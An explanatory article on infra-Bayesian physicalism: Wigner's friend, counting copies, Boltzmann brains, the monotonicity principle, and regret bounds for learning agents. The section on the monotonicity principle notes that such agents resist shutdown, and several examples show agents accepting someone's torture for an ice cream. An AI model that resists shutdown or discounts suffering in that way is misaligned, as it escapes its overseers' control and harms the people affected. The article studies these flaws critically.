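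The two interpretations can lead to different actions when someone experiments on the agent itself. In Eugene Wigner's thought experiment, a friend measures a particle's spin inside a sealed laboratory. Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend, using a measurement sensitive to both of her possible results. If nothing has collapsed, and the friend behaves the same way whatever she saw, Wigner is certain to get one particular result. But a friend who thinks her own observation collapsed the state will expect Wigner to get that result only half the time.

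*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends a version of the Wigner's friend thought experiment by Veronika Baumann and Časlav Brukner in which the friend acts on her prediction. Her loss depends only on what Wigner observes, which her actions influence. If she believes in collapse, her best policy is to take the same action whatever she sees. The infra-Bayesian friend chooses a different policy, the one that is best if the laboratory evolves without collapse. The model also implies that Wigner's observation is certain to be realised when the friend always takes the same action.

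Kosoy argues that the Copenhagen interpretation gives Wigner and his friend contradictory beliefs here. A commenter replied that the two disagree only about when the collapse happened, not about what either of them measured, so Copenhagen still works as a rule for predicting observations. This is a fair defence of the rule as a tool for physicists, but the friend has to act before Wigner measures anything, and her choice depends on whether she applies the collapse to herself.

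### How Kosoy's view of many-worlds changed

In April 2022 Kosoy held that many-worlds is false, telling AXRP that "there's no multiverse here". On her account, the universe runs as few computations as possible while obeying the Born rule for each observable. She allowed for several copies of an observer only during exotic experiments, such as one that makes branches with different memories interfere. She called the work very preliminary. She had sketched a proof but was fully confident of it only in some simple special cases.

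The qubit counterexamples contradict this picture, at least within the 2024 model, because two copies exist without any exotic experiment. In a later review of the article, Kosoy says that copies in different branches can coexist, as in many-worlds, but that the universe realises only some of the branches. The review refers to the non-monotonic version of the theory, which appeared in April 2025. She adds that, given decoherence (the process by which contact with the surroundings stops branches from interfering), any statistical test that any copy runs will eventually confirm the Copenhagen probabilities.

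So Kosoy has changed her mind about how many branches there are in ordinary situations, but she still takes the Born rule to hold for each observable separately and leaves the correlations between them open. She writes in her review that a well-defined probability distribution determines which branches are realised. This is more than Theorem 4.19 establishes, because the theorem limits the worst-case probability of only one event at a time. As with X and Y, the joint distribution that decides the agent's score can depend on what the agent values. Kosoy notes that the quantum results still need rechecking for *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*.

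### Objections about observables and the wavefunction

One critic asked why an infra-Bayesian agent couldn't work equally well with any mathematically precise interpretation of quantum mechanics, including one that builds its branches from a chosen set of observables. The reply was that the agent could give each branch its Born probability and minimise the expected loss, but the result would depend on which observables were used to define the branches. Physicalism is instead based on which computations are realised, a question that makes sense however one describes the physics.

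The model includes every observable, so it doesn't have to favour any of them. Kosoy contrasts this with the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, which adds definite particle positions to the quantum state. That interpretation requires everything an agent observes to depend only on positions, and she thinks this condition probably doesn't hold even for humans.

Including every observable is less arbitrary than selecting some, but it still affects the number of copies. In the qubit example, the agent needs one copy when the memory tape is the only observable, and usually has two when all observables are included. Healey, in *Quantum Measurement without Ontology*, points out that measuring a quantum observable doesn't generally reveal its value. A critic who agrees could object to a model that counts copies using outcomes it assigns to every observable, measured or not.

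The article also acknowledges that its model relies on a hand-specified boundary between agent and environment, which physicalism was supposed to make unnecessary, and stipulates how the agent's policy affects the physics. A realistic version would need what the article calls a theory of origin, an account of how the agent comes to exist in the universe, but nobody has formalised one yet.

Another objection is that if other branches don't exist, it's hard to see how an experiment could make them interfere with this one. Kosoy, who still held her earlier view at the time, answered that the wavefunction, the mathematical object that contains all the amplitudes, does have other branches but is only an intermediate step in calculating what happens. On that view, only the outcomes of the observables physically exist.

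Others also deny that the wavefunction is physically real. Healey still regards quantum states as objective, while according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, QBists interpret them as personal to the agent who uses them. One commenter argued that anyone who treats collapse as a real event must also treat the wavefunction as real, since otherwise there is nothing to collapse. That is a problem for some versions of the Copenhagen interpretation, but not for the infra-Bayesian model, which has no collapse.

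A reader also doubted that probability distributions could represent interference. Kosoy replied that no theorem rules this out, and that the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation already represents interference this way. In the qubit example, interference appears in the Born probabilities of the three-result measurement, which depend on both branches.

Bell's theorem, the one people usually have in mind, rules out only local theories of this type, in which no influence travels faster than light. Kosoy told AXRP in 2022 that her interpretation was definitely not local, although she believed it was compatible with special relativity. In the later discussion, she thought it might be local in some sense, because Bell's argument assumes ordinary probabilities and a single outcome for each experiment, and the infra-Bayesian model has neither.

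### Why exact copies count once

The two copies in the qubit example have seen different things, so they are different computations. Copies with exactly the same history count as one computation in the theory. Whether physics fixes a computation's output doesn't depend on how many machines run it. If an agent values a certain simulated life at 5, it also values a universe with ten exact copies of that life at 5. The agent also doesn't consider itself ten times as likely to be in that universe as in one with a single copy.

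Kosoy defended this on the AXRP podcast by arguing that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers running the same program in different rooms look like two copies, and moving them into the same room doesn't seem to change that. But a single computer might also calculate every byte twice to guard against errors caused by cosmic rays, or just have thicker wires, and it isn't obvious at what point two copies become one.

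Unlike thicker wires, larger amplitudes make a difference, because they raise a branch's Born probability and therefore both limits on how often the universe must realise that branch.

One critic proposed weighing experiences without counting machines, by adding up how often an experience occurs across all the programs that could generate a universe, with more weight on simpler programs. The critic saw nothing incoherent in this. The reply was that a program's simplicity is separate from the number of places where a mind runs. The proposal still requires counting occurrences within each universe, so it has the same difficulty with the doubled bytes.

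### Robots that multiply

Kosoy has used a population of robots to show how copying disturbs ordinary probabilities. The example, from the older framework, concerns what a randomly chosen robot would remember. In the simplest version, a robot in state 0 moves to state 1, and a robot in state 1 turns into two robots, one in each state.

Starting from one robot in state 0, there are two robots after two steps, and half of them remember going from state 1 back to state 0. One step later there are three robots, and only a third remember that move, because the robot that stayed in state 1 has more descendants. So no single probability distribution over histories describes a randomly chosen robot at both times.

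In this simple version the shares eventually converge, and Kosoy concluded that a Bayesian hypothesis exists for it. Letting the robots choose their actions makes the problem harder. Suppose action c sends each robot to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability. Action a doubles every robot in state 0 and leaves the others unchanged, while action b doubles every robot in state 1.

If the robots all follow c with a, two thirds of them will remember that c led to state 0, but only one third will if they all follow c with b. The probability a robot should assign to the result of c therefore depends on what it does afterwards, much as the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem depend on the choice that follows.

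The infra-Bayesian solution is similar too. The hypothesis leaves open when someone samples a robot and what policy the robots followed until then, and it uses the Nirvana trick to handle wrong guesses about the policy. Kosoy argues that the average robot can learn this hypothesis, even if the average gives some robots more weight than others, as long as the weights are fixed. She concludes that an agent doesn't have to settle on one correct way to count minds. She also expects the robots to achieve the best possible average utility, but hasn't verified this.

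### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is an observer that forms by chance, for example when drifting particles assemble into a working brain with a full set of false memories. This is extremely unlikely in any one place, but if a universe lasts long enough, such brains could outnumber ordinary observers. An agent that reasoned by counting observers would then have to conclude that it was probably a Boltzmann brain. An infra-Bayesian physicalist doesn't count observers, so the number of Boltzmann brains alone doesn't force it to that conclusion.

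The fair policy constraint excludes any history whose earlier steps the universe never ran, including the false histories that Boltzmann brains remember. If a brain forms with memories of a ten-year career that never happened, what it does next has no effect on a policy's score.

The constraint concerns the sequence of inputs and doesn't require an unbroken physical life. Kosoy told AXRP that an agent can sleep or undergo anaesthesia and still meet it, as long as its observations and actions resume where they left off. The agent can choose its policy as if its memories were true, although none of this proves that it isn't a Boltzmann brain.

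Quantum theory gives less protection against Boltzmann brains. Suppose each region of a universe independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a particular kind of Boltzmann brain. In a single region, the agent could use Theorem 4.19 to treat the brain as almost certainly absent. Across ten trillion regions, the Born probability that at least one forms is about 0.99995, so the agent would have to treat it as almost certainly present.

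A large enough universe might also get around the fair policy constraint. The constraint requires the universe to run the earlier steps of a history, but not in one place or in the right order. Chance could produce one brain that remembers the first day of the imaginary career, another that remembers the first two days, and so on up to ten years. The whole career would then seem to count under the literal definition, even though nobody had lived it.

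## Checking whether the agent can count anything as bad

An infra-Bayesian agent can ignore every world that isn't minimal only if its values never make a world worse for containing more. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 theory imposes this condition on all its agents as the monotonicity principle. If the outputs of all programs stay the same, the agent's utility must not fall when the universe realises more of them. A smaller set α means that physics fixes more outputs, so in symbols the principle is

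U(y, α′) ≥ U(y, α) whenever α′ is a subset of α that contains y.

Such an agent can't count any computation the universe might run as bad, even a simulation of someone in agony. Kosoy described the principle on the AXRP podcast as the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

### The red room and the green room

Kosoy's example is a selfish agent that cares about only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It has no memory, so it can't experience moving from one to the other. One program computes what the agent does after seeing red, and another computes what it does after seeing green. The universe may run neither program, only one, or both.

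Under the monotonicity principle, having neither red nor green must be the worst case and having both must be the best, though ties are possible. The principle doesn't rank red alone against green alone. Here are three invented utility functions, two that satisfy the principle and one that doesn't.

| What the universe runs | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
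| Red only | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Green only | 7 | 0 | −5 |
| Both | 7 | 10 | 5 |

The agent in the third column loves red rooms and is indifferent to green ones. If a lever determines which of the two rooms it sees, it will choose red. But it would never give anything up to avoid seeing a green room as well. The agent in the last column would.

A reader asked whether the principle sets a baseline and the agent's real values add to it. Kosoy answered that the principle is only an inequality, and that the agent may have any utility function that satisfies it.

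The principle compares only worlds with the same program outputs. The agent's own choices are among those outputs, so its utility function can still penalize them. The agent in the earlier button example lost 0.1 by pressing, and this didn't break the principle. A designer could likewise attach a large penalty to choosing torture. The penalty would apply only to the choice, so the agent still wouldn't mind torture that came about in some way the designer hadn't thought of. Kosoy doubts that the dependence on outputs makes much difference overall.

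### No world is worse than nothing

Destroying the universe is therefore always the worst outcome. Creating another world with no causal connection to this one can never be a net loss, whatever happens there. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself can never make the outcome worse. Kosoy and Appel noticed that this makes it harder to get such an agent to accept being shut down.

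The proposed utility function for selfish agents, for example, judges a universe by the copy that is best off. If a copy's history stops early, the agent fills in the rest with the worst possible continuation.

Suppose an agent can live for up to three days, and each day is worth from 0 (agony) to 10. If it dies after a first day worth 10, the total is 10, because the worst continuation adds nothing. If it instead spends the other two days in agony, the total is also 10. The agent therefore never has a reason to prefer death to agony. It also wouldn't object if someone made 99 copies of it and tortured them all, as long as one other instance of it had three good days.

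Kosoy and Appel called this odd. People can imagine worlds they would describe as worse than nothing, and it is not obviously incoherent to prefer that such worlds not exist.

### Why causing a bad computation costs nothing

The principle follows from the bridge transform, which never rules out that extra computations are running. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of unknown things smaller than quantum fields, which could, for all the agent knows, encode a great many suffering people. Under the maximin rule, the agent assumes the worst about them. Since the worst case already includes the suffering, the agent loses nothing by causing it.

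Suppose a designer ignores the principle and writes a utility function that adds 5 for a red room and subtracts 8 for a green one. By Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 3.1, the agent acts as if each world were only as good as the worst world that contains it.

| What the universe runs | Utility the designer wrote | Utility the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −8 |
| Red only | 5 | −3 |
| Green only | −8 | −8 |
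| Both | −3 | −3 |

In the last column, adding a green room never changes the value. Adding 8 to each number gives 0, 5, 0 and 5, the values of an agent that likes red rooms and is indifferent to green ones. The designer's dislike of green rooms therefore has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

### The torture and the ice cream

One critic of infra-Bayesianism argues that the problem doesn't depend on physicalism. The critic assumes that when exact copies of a person are tortured in exactly the same way, the badness grows more slowly than the number of copies. Many people share the intuition that torturing two perfect clones identically may be no worse than torturing one, or only somewhat worse.

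The agent receives an offer. If it creates a new person and tortures that person for a hundred years, a child gets an ice cream. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The agent has no information about some parts of the universe, such as the insides of quarks.
2. In the worst case, those parts contain an enormous number of copies of every possible torture, including the one in the offer.
3. One more copy of this torture therefore adds almost nothing to the total badness.
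4. The worst case contains no hidden copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because those would be good.
5. The ice cream therefore counts at its full value, which outweighs the extra torture, and the agent accepts.

The number of hidden copies needed depends on how badness grows. Suppose the first torture lowers utility by 1,000,000 units and the ice cream raises it by 1.

| How total badness grows with the number of copies | Hidden copies needed before one more costs less than the ice cream |
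|---|---|
| Copies after the first don't count | 1 |
| With the logarithm | about 1.4 million |
| With the square root | about 250 billion |
| In proportion to the number | no number is enough |

If badness grows without limit, the hypothesis must also put some limit on the number of hidden copies, however large. Otherwise every policy has an infinitely bad worst case and the agent can't compare them.

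Unlike the infra-Bayesian agent, which discounts only the torture, a Bayesian who discounts copies discounts the torture and the ice cream by about the same factor and refuses the offer. A very large universe may well contain other copies of both, but the Bayesian has no reason to expect more copies of one than of the other.

### The premise that does the work

Discounting copies isn't enough by itself to make the agent accept. If badness grows with the square root of the number of copies and the hypothesis allows at most ten hidden copies, one more torture still adds about 154,000 to the total badness, and the agent refuses. The argument also requires a hypothesis under which nearly anything might be running unobserved.

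Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesianism leads to the monotonicity principle only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty that allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism includes this assumption because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed description. She conjectures that this good behaviour is important for learning, but doesn't know whether it is necessary.

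The agent's prior matters as well. Suppose copies after the first don't count, and the agent gives probability p to a second hypothesis, under which there are no hidden copies. Under the original hypothesis, accepting is better by 1. Under the second, accepting is worse by 999,999. Accepting therefore changes the agent's score by

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 999,999 = 1 − 1,000,000p,

so the agent refuses if p is above one in a million.

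Observations are unlikely to change p, because hidden copies leave no trace. One reader objected that an infra-Bayesian agent soon learns that many things are better than they could be, for example that the chair in the room isn't broken. The agent can learn this about chairs, but it can't look inside quarks, so the designer has to give the second hypothesis its weight.

In the 2021 version of physicalism, the designer can't supply such a hypothesis, because the bridge transform puts the hidden copies back whatever belief about physics the designer starts from. The critic's argument therefore succeeds against that theory. It is weaker against infra-Bayesianism in general, where it shows only that an agent with a badly chosen prior could be indifferent to suffering.

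### Living with the principle

Asked how the framework could describe people, who can easily imagine fates worse than death, Kosoy said that she didn't know. She then listed six possibilities, roughly from boring to weird:

1. The framework is wrong.
2. The framework is incomplete, and some extension removes the principle.
3. Humans aren't physicalist agents, although the framework may still be useful for AI.
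4. Humans aren't physicalist agents, and if they thought for long enough they would correctly come to believe in a physicalist deity or someone running a simulation.
5. The universe can run only finitely many computations, so valuing some of them amounts to opposing the others that would take their place.
6. People are confused when they think hell is worse than death. Perhaps people in hell have no conscious experience.

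The third possibility would explain why people break the principle, but it wouldn't make a physicalist AI safe for them. An AI that can't represent a preference against suffering can't fully share the values of people who have one. Kosoy and Appel suggested that people might need a separate theory that adds, to a description of the physical universe, a rule about which of several copies "I" will turn out to be.

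The sixth possibility assumes that only an agent's best-off future copy matters. On this view, if something worse than death happens to a person, their experience could pass to a "dead copy" instead. But this view already assumes the monotonicity principle, so it gives no independent reason to accept the principle.

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel also suggested that an agent might prefer death because it believes something better could follow. The agent hasn't died before, so it can't be certain that death is the end. Suppose continued agony is worth 2, death is worth 0 if nothing follows, and a particular afterlife would be worth 50. If the agent gives a weight of 0.1 to a hypothesis that guarantees this afterlife, it values death at 5 and prefers it to agony. If the weight falls to 0.03, death is worth only 1.5 and the agent prefers the agony. People who would rather die than be tortured don't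 usually change their minds when they become more confident that there is no afterlife, so this seems a poor account of what people want.

A reader suggested that our ancestors had to avoid certain injuries under almost all circumstances, so they evolved an aversion to suffering strong enough to make us sometimes prefer not to exist. The reader thought that a mind with unlimited computing power would lack this preference. Even if the preference arose this way, it isn't necessarily a mistake, since people's other values have evolutionary origins too.

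A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. She wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting some strange philosophical claim.

### Whether better uses would crowd out suffering

In a practical version of Kosoy's fifth possibility, a powerful AI that obeyed the principle might create little suffering because it could use the same resources to create happiness. Suppose the universe has room for 100 lives, and a happy life is worth 1 and a tortured one 0. A universe full of happy lives is worth 100, and replacing one with a tortured life reduces the total to 99, so the agent tortures nobody.

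Now suppose that torturing one person makes room for three more lives. The universe has 103 places, one of them for the tortured person, and the agent scores 102. It accepts this trade, but it would refuse if it could count a tortured life as −1,000. Competition for resources prevents suffering that has no use, but in the ice-cream offer, suffering produces something the agent wants.

The reply also assumes that the agent won't run out of good things to create. If exact copies count only once, the agent has to keep finding different lives. A reader pictured it filling the universe with the best possible lives, then slightly worse ones, and so on. An agent that could count lives as bad would stop when the next one was no better than nothing, but under the monotonicity principle, no life counts as worse than nothing. The universe would probably fill up before the agent ran out of different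 good lives, but this is a guess about how many there are, and the agent's values don't guarantee it.

Kosoy's account also covers infinite universes, which tend to run every possible computation. Every policy does about equally well in such universes, so they hardly affect the agent's choice.

### Counting every copy in full

The agent could refuse the ice-cream offer if each additional copy of a torture were as bad as the first. Suppose at most N hidden copies can exist. In the worst case there are N tortures if the agent refuses and N + 1 if it accepts, so accepting makes the worst case worse by the full 1,000,000.

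Physicalism would need extensive changes to allow this, since it treats exact copies as a single computation. The change also works only if the limit applies to hidden copies alone. If the universe has a fixed capacity and the hypothesis limits the total number of copies to N, the worst case contains N tortures whether the agent accepts or refuses, because the new torture takes the place of a hidden one. The agent therefore accepts the offer even though it counts every copy in full.

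### Measuring from a state of disorder

Another reader wanted to keep the pessimism but have the agent assume that whatever it doesn't understand will do harm, since random changes to a city or a human body almost always make things worse. But this is only true of things that are better than they would be at random. On a multiple-choice test with five options per question, guessing scores 20 per cent on average. Someone who deliberately picks wrong answers scores 0, so randomly changing those answers would raise the score. Similarly, meteorites hitting a minefield might improve it by setting off some of the mines.

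The reader proposed giving zero utility to the state that an environment reaches after enough random disturbance. The agent would then assume that anything it doesn't know pushes utility towards zero, making good plans turn out worse than hoped and terrible situations less terrible.

This wouldn't help in the torture case. If the hidden parts of the universe can contain any amount of good or bad, there is a world where hidden good exactly cancels the torture. Accepting and refusing would then both score zero, and the agent would have no reason to refuse.

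The agent would also lose the guarantee that justifies the maximin rule. Suppose one policy always yields −1, and another could yield anything from −100 to 1. The value closest to zero is −1 for the first policy and 0 for the second, so the agent chooses the second and risks getting −100.

It could also no longer leave out mixtures. If one world is worth −100 and another is worth 100, an even mixture of them is worth 0 and would decide the score, although neither world has a value close to zero. The reader said they did not know how the proposal would affect the theory's proofs.

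### Hypotheses in which a program isn't running

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) develops Kosoy's second possibility, using mathematics that Kosoy supplied. It extends the framework mainly by broadening the definition of a hypothesis so that the agent can believe a program isn't running.

A "computationalist hypothesis" is a set of measures on pairs (y, α), with no physical state φ. Like the joint belief Θ in the 2021 theory, the set is closed and convex, its measures have a total weight of at most 1, and removing weight from a member always gives another member. It must also meet two conditions:

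1. A measure gives weight to a pair (y, α) only if y is in α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, take any measure in the set, replace each y with s(y), and delete the weight on any pair where s(y) isn't in α. The result must also be in the set.

Suppose there are three computational universes, 1, 2 and 3, and the hypothesis allows the pair (1, {1, 2, 3}) with a weight of 1. By condition 2, it must also allow (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}). If nothing in physics distinguishes the three, the agent has to accept that any of them might be the true one.

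In the 2021 theory, allowing (1, {1, 2, 3}) also meant allowing (1, {1}), in which every program runs. The new definition drops this requirement, so a hypothesis that contains only the three pairs above is valid. Under that hypothesis, no program is running.

Condition 2 still restricts what an agent can believe. For instance, if the output of one program determines whether a second program runs, the first program must be running too. Suppose the universe runs a simulation of torture exactly when some test outputs 0. If the test weren't running, some allowed α would contain one universe where the test outputs 0 and another where it outputs 1. By condition 2, either universe could be the true one without any change to α. But α determines whether the simulation is running, so the simulation would run in both cases or in neither, which contradicts the assumption.

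### The conservative bridge transform

An agent also needs a way to get from a theory of physics to one of these hypotheses. The conservative bridge transform does this in four steps, starting from a joint belief Θ about computations and physics:

1. Calculate the 2021 bridge transform, Br(Θ).
2. Keep only its maximal members, which realise as little as possible. A member is maximal if moving weight from a triple (y, α, φ) to one with the same y and φ and a larger α, or adding weight, always leads outside Br(Θ).
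3. Apply every replacement s to the members that remain, deleting weight as in condition 2, and add the results to the set.
4. Add all mixtures, the boundary, and everything obtainable by removing weight.

Discarding the physical state φ leaves a computationalist hypothesis. The third step is included because keeping only maximal members could violate condition 2. Ogren proves that the transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis from some physical description. If the agent treats α as the physical state and applies the transform again, it gets the same hypothesis.

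Suppose an agent can press a button or wait. Pressing it runs a simulation of someone suffering, displays the simulation's output, and gives a child an ice cream. If the agent waits, nothing physical depends on the simulation's output. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output and about its own action. The suffering is worth −100, however many times the simulation runs, and the ice cream is worth 1.

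| Policy | Score with the 2021 transform | Score with the conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −99 | −99 |
| Wait | −100 | 0 |

With the 2021 transform, the simulation might be running somewhere even if the agent waits, so the agent presses the button for the ice cream. With the conservative transform, waiting means the simulation doesn't run, so the agent waits.

The new definitions also mean that a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge a universe by the copy that is best off. It could instead use the average over its different copies, or the copy that is worst off.

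They don't change the rule that exact copies count once. If a second laboratory is certain to run the same simulation anyway, waiting scores −100 and pressing scores −99, so the agent presses.

### What the new definitions cost

The conservative transform can make an agent overconfident. If the agent knows nothing about how computations relate to physics, the transform makes it certain that they are unrelated. It also gives up the 2021 transform's guarantee that adding detail to a description only narrows the possibilities. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar way of escaping the principle in 2021. They called it "cheap" and expected that losing this guarantee would damage the agent's ability to learn.

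Nobody has yet shown how serious the damage is. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents the biggest remaining gap in the framework. Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle reflects something true about learning, namely that an agent can find out that a program is running but can't become confident through experience that a program isn't running.

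An agent that can count suffering as bad may also have to limit how it reasons. A physicalist agent values a computation the same wherever it happens, so a detailed simulation of a suffering person inside its own reasoning is as bad as one anywhere else. It will therefore avoid such simulations and use rougher methods, such as inferring that an experience would be unpleasant without working out exactly how.

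This is good for anyone who might be simulated, but it could stop the agent from learning what it needs to know. Kosoy's sketch of how a physicalist agent could learn mathematics assumes that the side effects of its computations can be ignored. Ogren suggests that the agent might need to be somewhat willing to take the risk, for example by not minding what it runs on a single trusted computer.

### Whether minimal worlds still decide

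The argument about minimal worlds still applies to any agent whose utility satisfies the monotonicity principle. It depends only on the agent's values and on each world containing a minimal one, so it doesn't matter which transform produced the hypothesis.

For an agent that counts some computations as bad, the conservative transform removes many of the larger worlds in advance. But it compares two worlds only if they have the same physical state. If the agent's theory of physics explicitly leaves open whether something is running, both possibilities remain.

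As in the ice-cream argument, but with a server in place of the quarks, suppose the agent with the button knows that a server in a locked room may or may not be running the same simulation. "Server on" and "server off" are different physical states, so the transform keeps a world of each kind. If the agent waits, the world with the server off is minimal, but the world with the server on is worse and determines the score. Waiting therefore scores −100 and pressing scores −99, so the agent again presses the button.

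The agent can now give weight to a second hypothesis, under which there is no server. If this hypothesis has probability p, waiting scores −100(1 − p) and pressing still scores −99, so the agent waits when p is above 0.01. The 2021 transform would have made the second hypothesis useless by allowing for a hidden run of the simulation under that hypothesis too.

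## What happens when the world-model or its basic objects are wrong

An infra-Bayesian agent considers the worst case only among the worlds its hypotheses allow, and the real world may not be one of them. The agent may be wrong about a simple fact, such as how often a coin lands heads. It may also be wrong about what the world is made of, in which case its goals may refer to things that don't exist.

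### Guarantees about a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7. A correct bet on heads or tails pays 1, and a wrong one pays 0. The agent's only hypothesis is a range for the probability of heads. By Kosoy's rule for such bets, a bet on heads is worth the lower end of the range, and a bet on tails is worth 1 minus the upper end.

| Range for heads | Bet | Guaranteed average | True average |
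|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Heads | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Tails | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Heads | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Tails | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The range from 0.4 to 0.8 contains the true probability, so both its guarantees hold. The true probability lies above the range from 0.4 to 0.6, so that range's guarantee for heads still holds but its guarantee for tails fails. A bet on tails earns 0.3 on average instead of at least 0.4. Given a choice between that bet and a certain 0.35, the agent takes the bet and does worse. With the wider range, it would have valued the bet at 0.2 and taken the 0.35.

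A slightly wrong hypothesis can't do much damage to a single bet. When utility runs from 0 to 1, moving from one probability distribution to another can't lower expected utility by more than the total variation distance between them. So if d is the distance from the true distribution to the nearest one in the set, then for any policy

true expected utility ≥ lowest expected utility over the set − d.

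The nearest probability in the narrow range is 0.6, so d is 0.1, and the bet on tails falls short of its guarantee by exactly this amount. The shortfall adds up over repeated bets, so an agent that bets on tails 1,000 times can expect to finish 100 below its guarantee.

By then it will have seen about 700 heads. If no flip had more than a 0.6 chance of heads, the probability of at least 700 heads would be below one in a billion. The agent can shift weight to the wider range if that is also among its hypotheses, but not if the narrow range is its only hypothesis. The designer could add a hypothesis that allows every probability from 0 to 1, which is certain to be true, but it guarantees nothing on either bet.

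When an agent has several hypotheses, its overall score isn't a guarantee either. The driver choosing between the bridge and the tunnel scored the bridge at 0.60, a weighted average of 2/3 and 1/2. If her second hypothesis contains the truth, the bridge may be clear only half the time. Her guarantee comes from whichever hypothesis contains the truth, and she doesn't know which does.

### An experiment in which the truth was always allowed

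The experiment by Aryal and colleagues with safe and risky worlds also tested Bayesian agents that explore. As before, one arm gave a reward 70 per cent of the time but might also carry a small chance of losing 1,000, while the other gave a reward 30 per cent of the time.

These agents used Thompson sampling, a standard way to keep exploring. At each step, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. In about 95 per cent of runs, regret was no higher than the figure in the last column below.

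| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Thompson, expects 99% risky | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson, expects 1% risky | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Thompson, expects 1% risky | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Exploration barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a lower median than the Thompson sampler with the right prior. Its bad runs look slightly worse than the sampler's, but the confidence intervals for the two agents' bad runs overlap heavily.

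The regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on the trapped arm. Each pull of that arm then adds 9.6 to regret on average in a risky world, and each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 in a safe one. A median regret of 39.6 in the mostly safe worlds therefore corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm out of 100. The agent learned which arm had the higher reward but hardly ever pulled it, because that arm might have a trap, and so it got almost none of the evidence that could have shown it the world was safe.

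None of this tests what happens when the truth lies outside the set. The infra-Bayesian agent allowed for both safe and risky worlds, and it was right about the payout rates and about which arm could have the trap. Only the Bayesian agents had misspecified beliefs. A harder test would put the trap on the worse arm, a possibility the infra-Bayesian agent's hypothesis rules out. The agent would settle on that arm because it seemed safe, expecting at least 0.3 a pull, but would lose an average of 9.7 a pull until the first catastrophe revealed the trap.

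The program also handles only finitely many outcomes and small collections of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Learning which partial description is true

Theoretical work has produced better bounds for agents that learn which of many sets contains the truth. Kosoy's 2024 thesis studies a repeated game. In each round, the agent picks an arm, and an adversary picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm. The agent then sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and collects a reward. The agent knows the list of hypotheses from the start, but not which one is true.

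In this game, regret after N rounds is

N × (the best reward per round that the true hypothesis guarantees) − (the expected total reward).

Low regret is a modest standard, because regret compares what the agent earns only with what the true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose a correct bet on a coin flip pays 1, and the true hypothesis is that the probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Betting on heads then guarantees an average of at least 0.4 a flip. If the coin actually lands heads 70 per cent of the time, an agent that bets at random averages 0.5 a flip. Its regret is negative because it earns more than the guaranteed 0.4, even though it could have averaged 0.7 by always betting on heads.

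Kosoy gives the example of a city that resets its traffic lights every day. The residents of one district make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis can specify the average total and leave the split open. Ordinary bandit methods don't fit this problem. Some assume that each setting of the lights always leads to the same distribution of traffic. Others let traffic change from day to day but assume that rewards vary smoothly with the settings, which fails if drivers suddenly change route once a red light gets too long.

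Her algorithm, called IUCB, is pessimistic within each hypothesis and optimistic about which hypothesis is true. From the hypotheses that still fit the evidence, it picks the one with the highest guarantee and keeps playing that hypothesis's best arm. If the arm delivers the guaranteed reward, the agent has no regret from those rounds, even if the hypothesis is false. If the average outcome is far enough outside what the hypothesis allows, the algorithm discards that hypothesis and any others that don't fit.

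The regret of this algorithm is at most of the order

(R/S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √N + D² × C,

ignoring logarithmic factors. D is the number of parameters that distinguish the hypotheses, W is the number of independent conditions each one imposes, C is the range of possible rewards, and R measures the size of the hypotheses' parameters. S is a number between 0 and 1 that gets close to zero when a hypothesis's conditions only graze the edge of the space of outcomes. A tiny error in the conditions can then make a large difference to which outcomes they allow, so learning takes longer.

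Since the regret grows with √N, the average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. Kosoy also proves a bound that grows only with the logarithm of N. This bound applies when any hypothesis that would lead the agent to choose a worse arm makes clearly different predictions about that arm.

These results don't cover the coin, because they require each hypothesis to fix some averages exactly and leave everything else open, as the traffic hypothesis does. When the only observation is heads or tails, only an exact probability and complete ignorance qualify. A range from 0.4 to 0.8 is easy to explain, but it is an inequality and may not be easy to learn. Kosoy reports that simple problems with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

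*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the approach to problems in which the agent's actions change its situation. Some of its hypotheses are extremely partial. In each situation, such a hypothesis recommends one action and predicts only that, if the agent takes it, the immediate reward plus a score for the next situation will average at least a certain amount. An agent could use this advice without knowing why it works or what would happen if it did something else.

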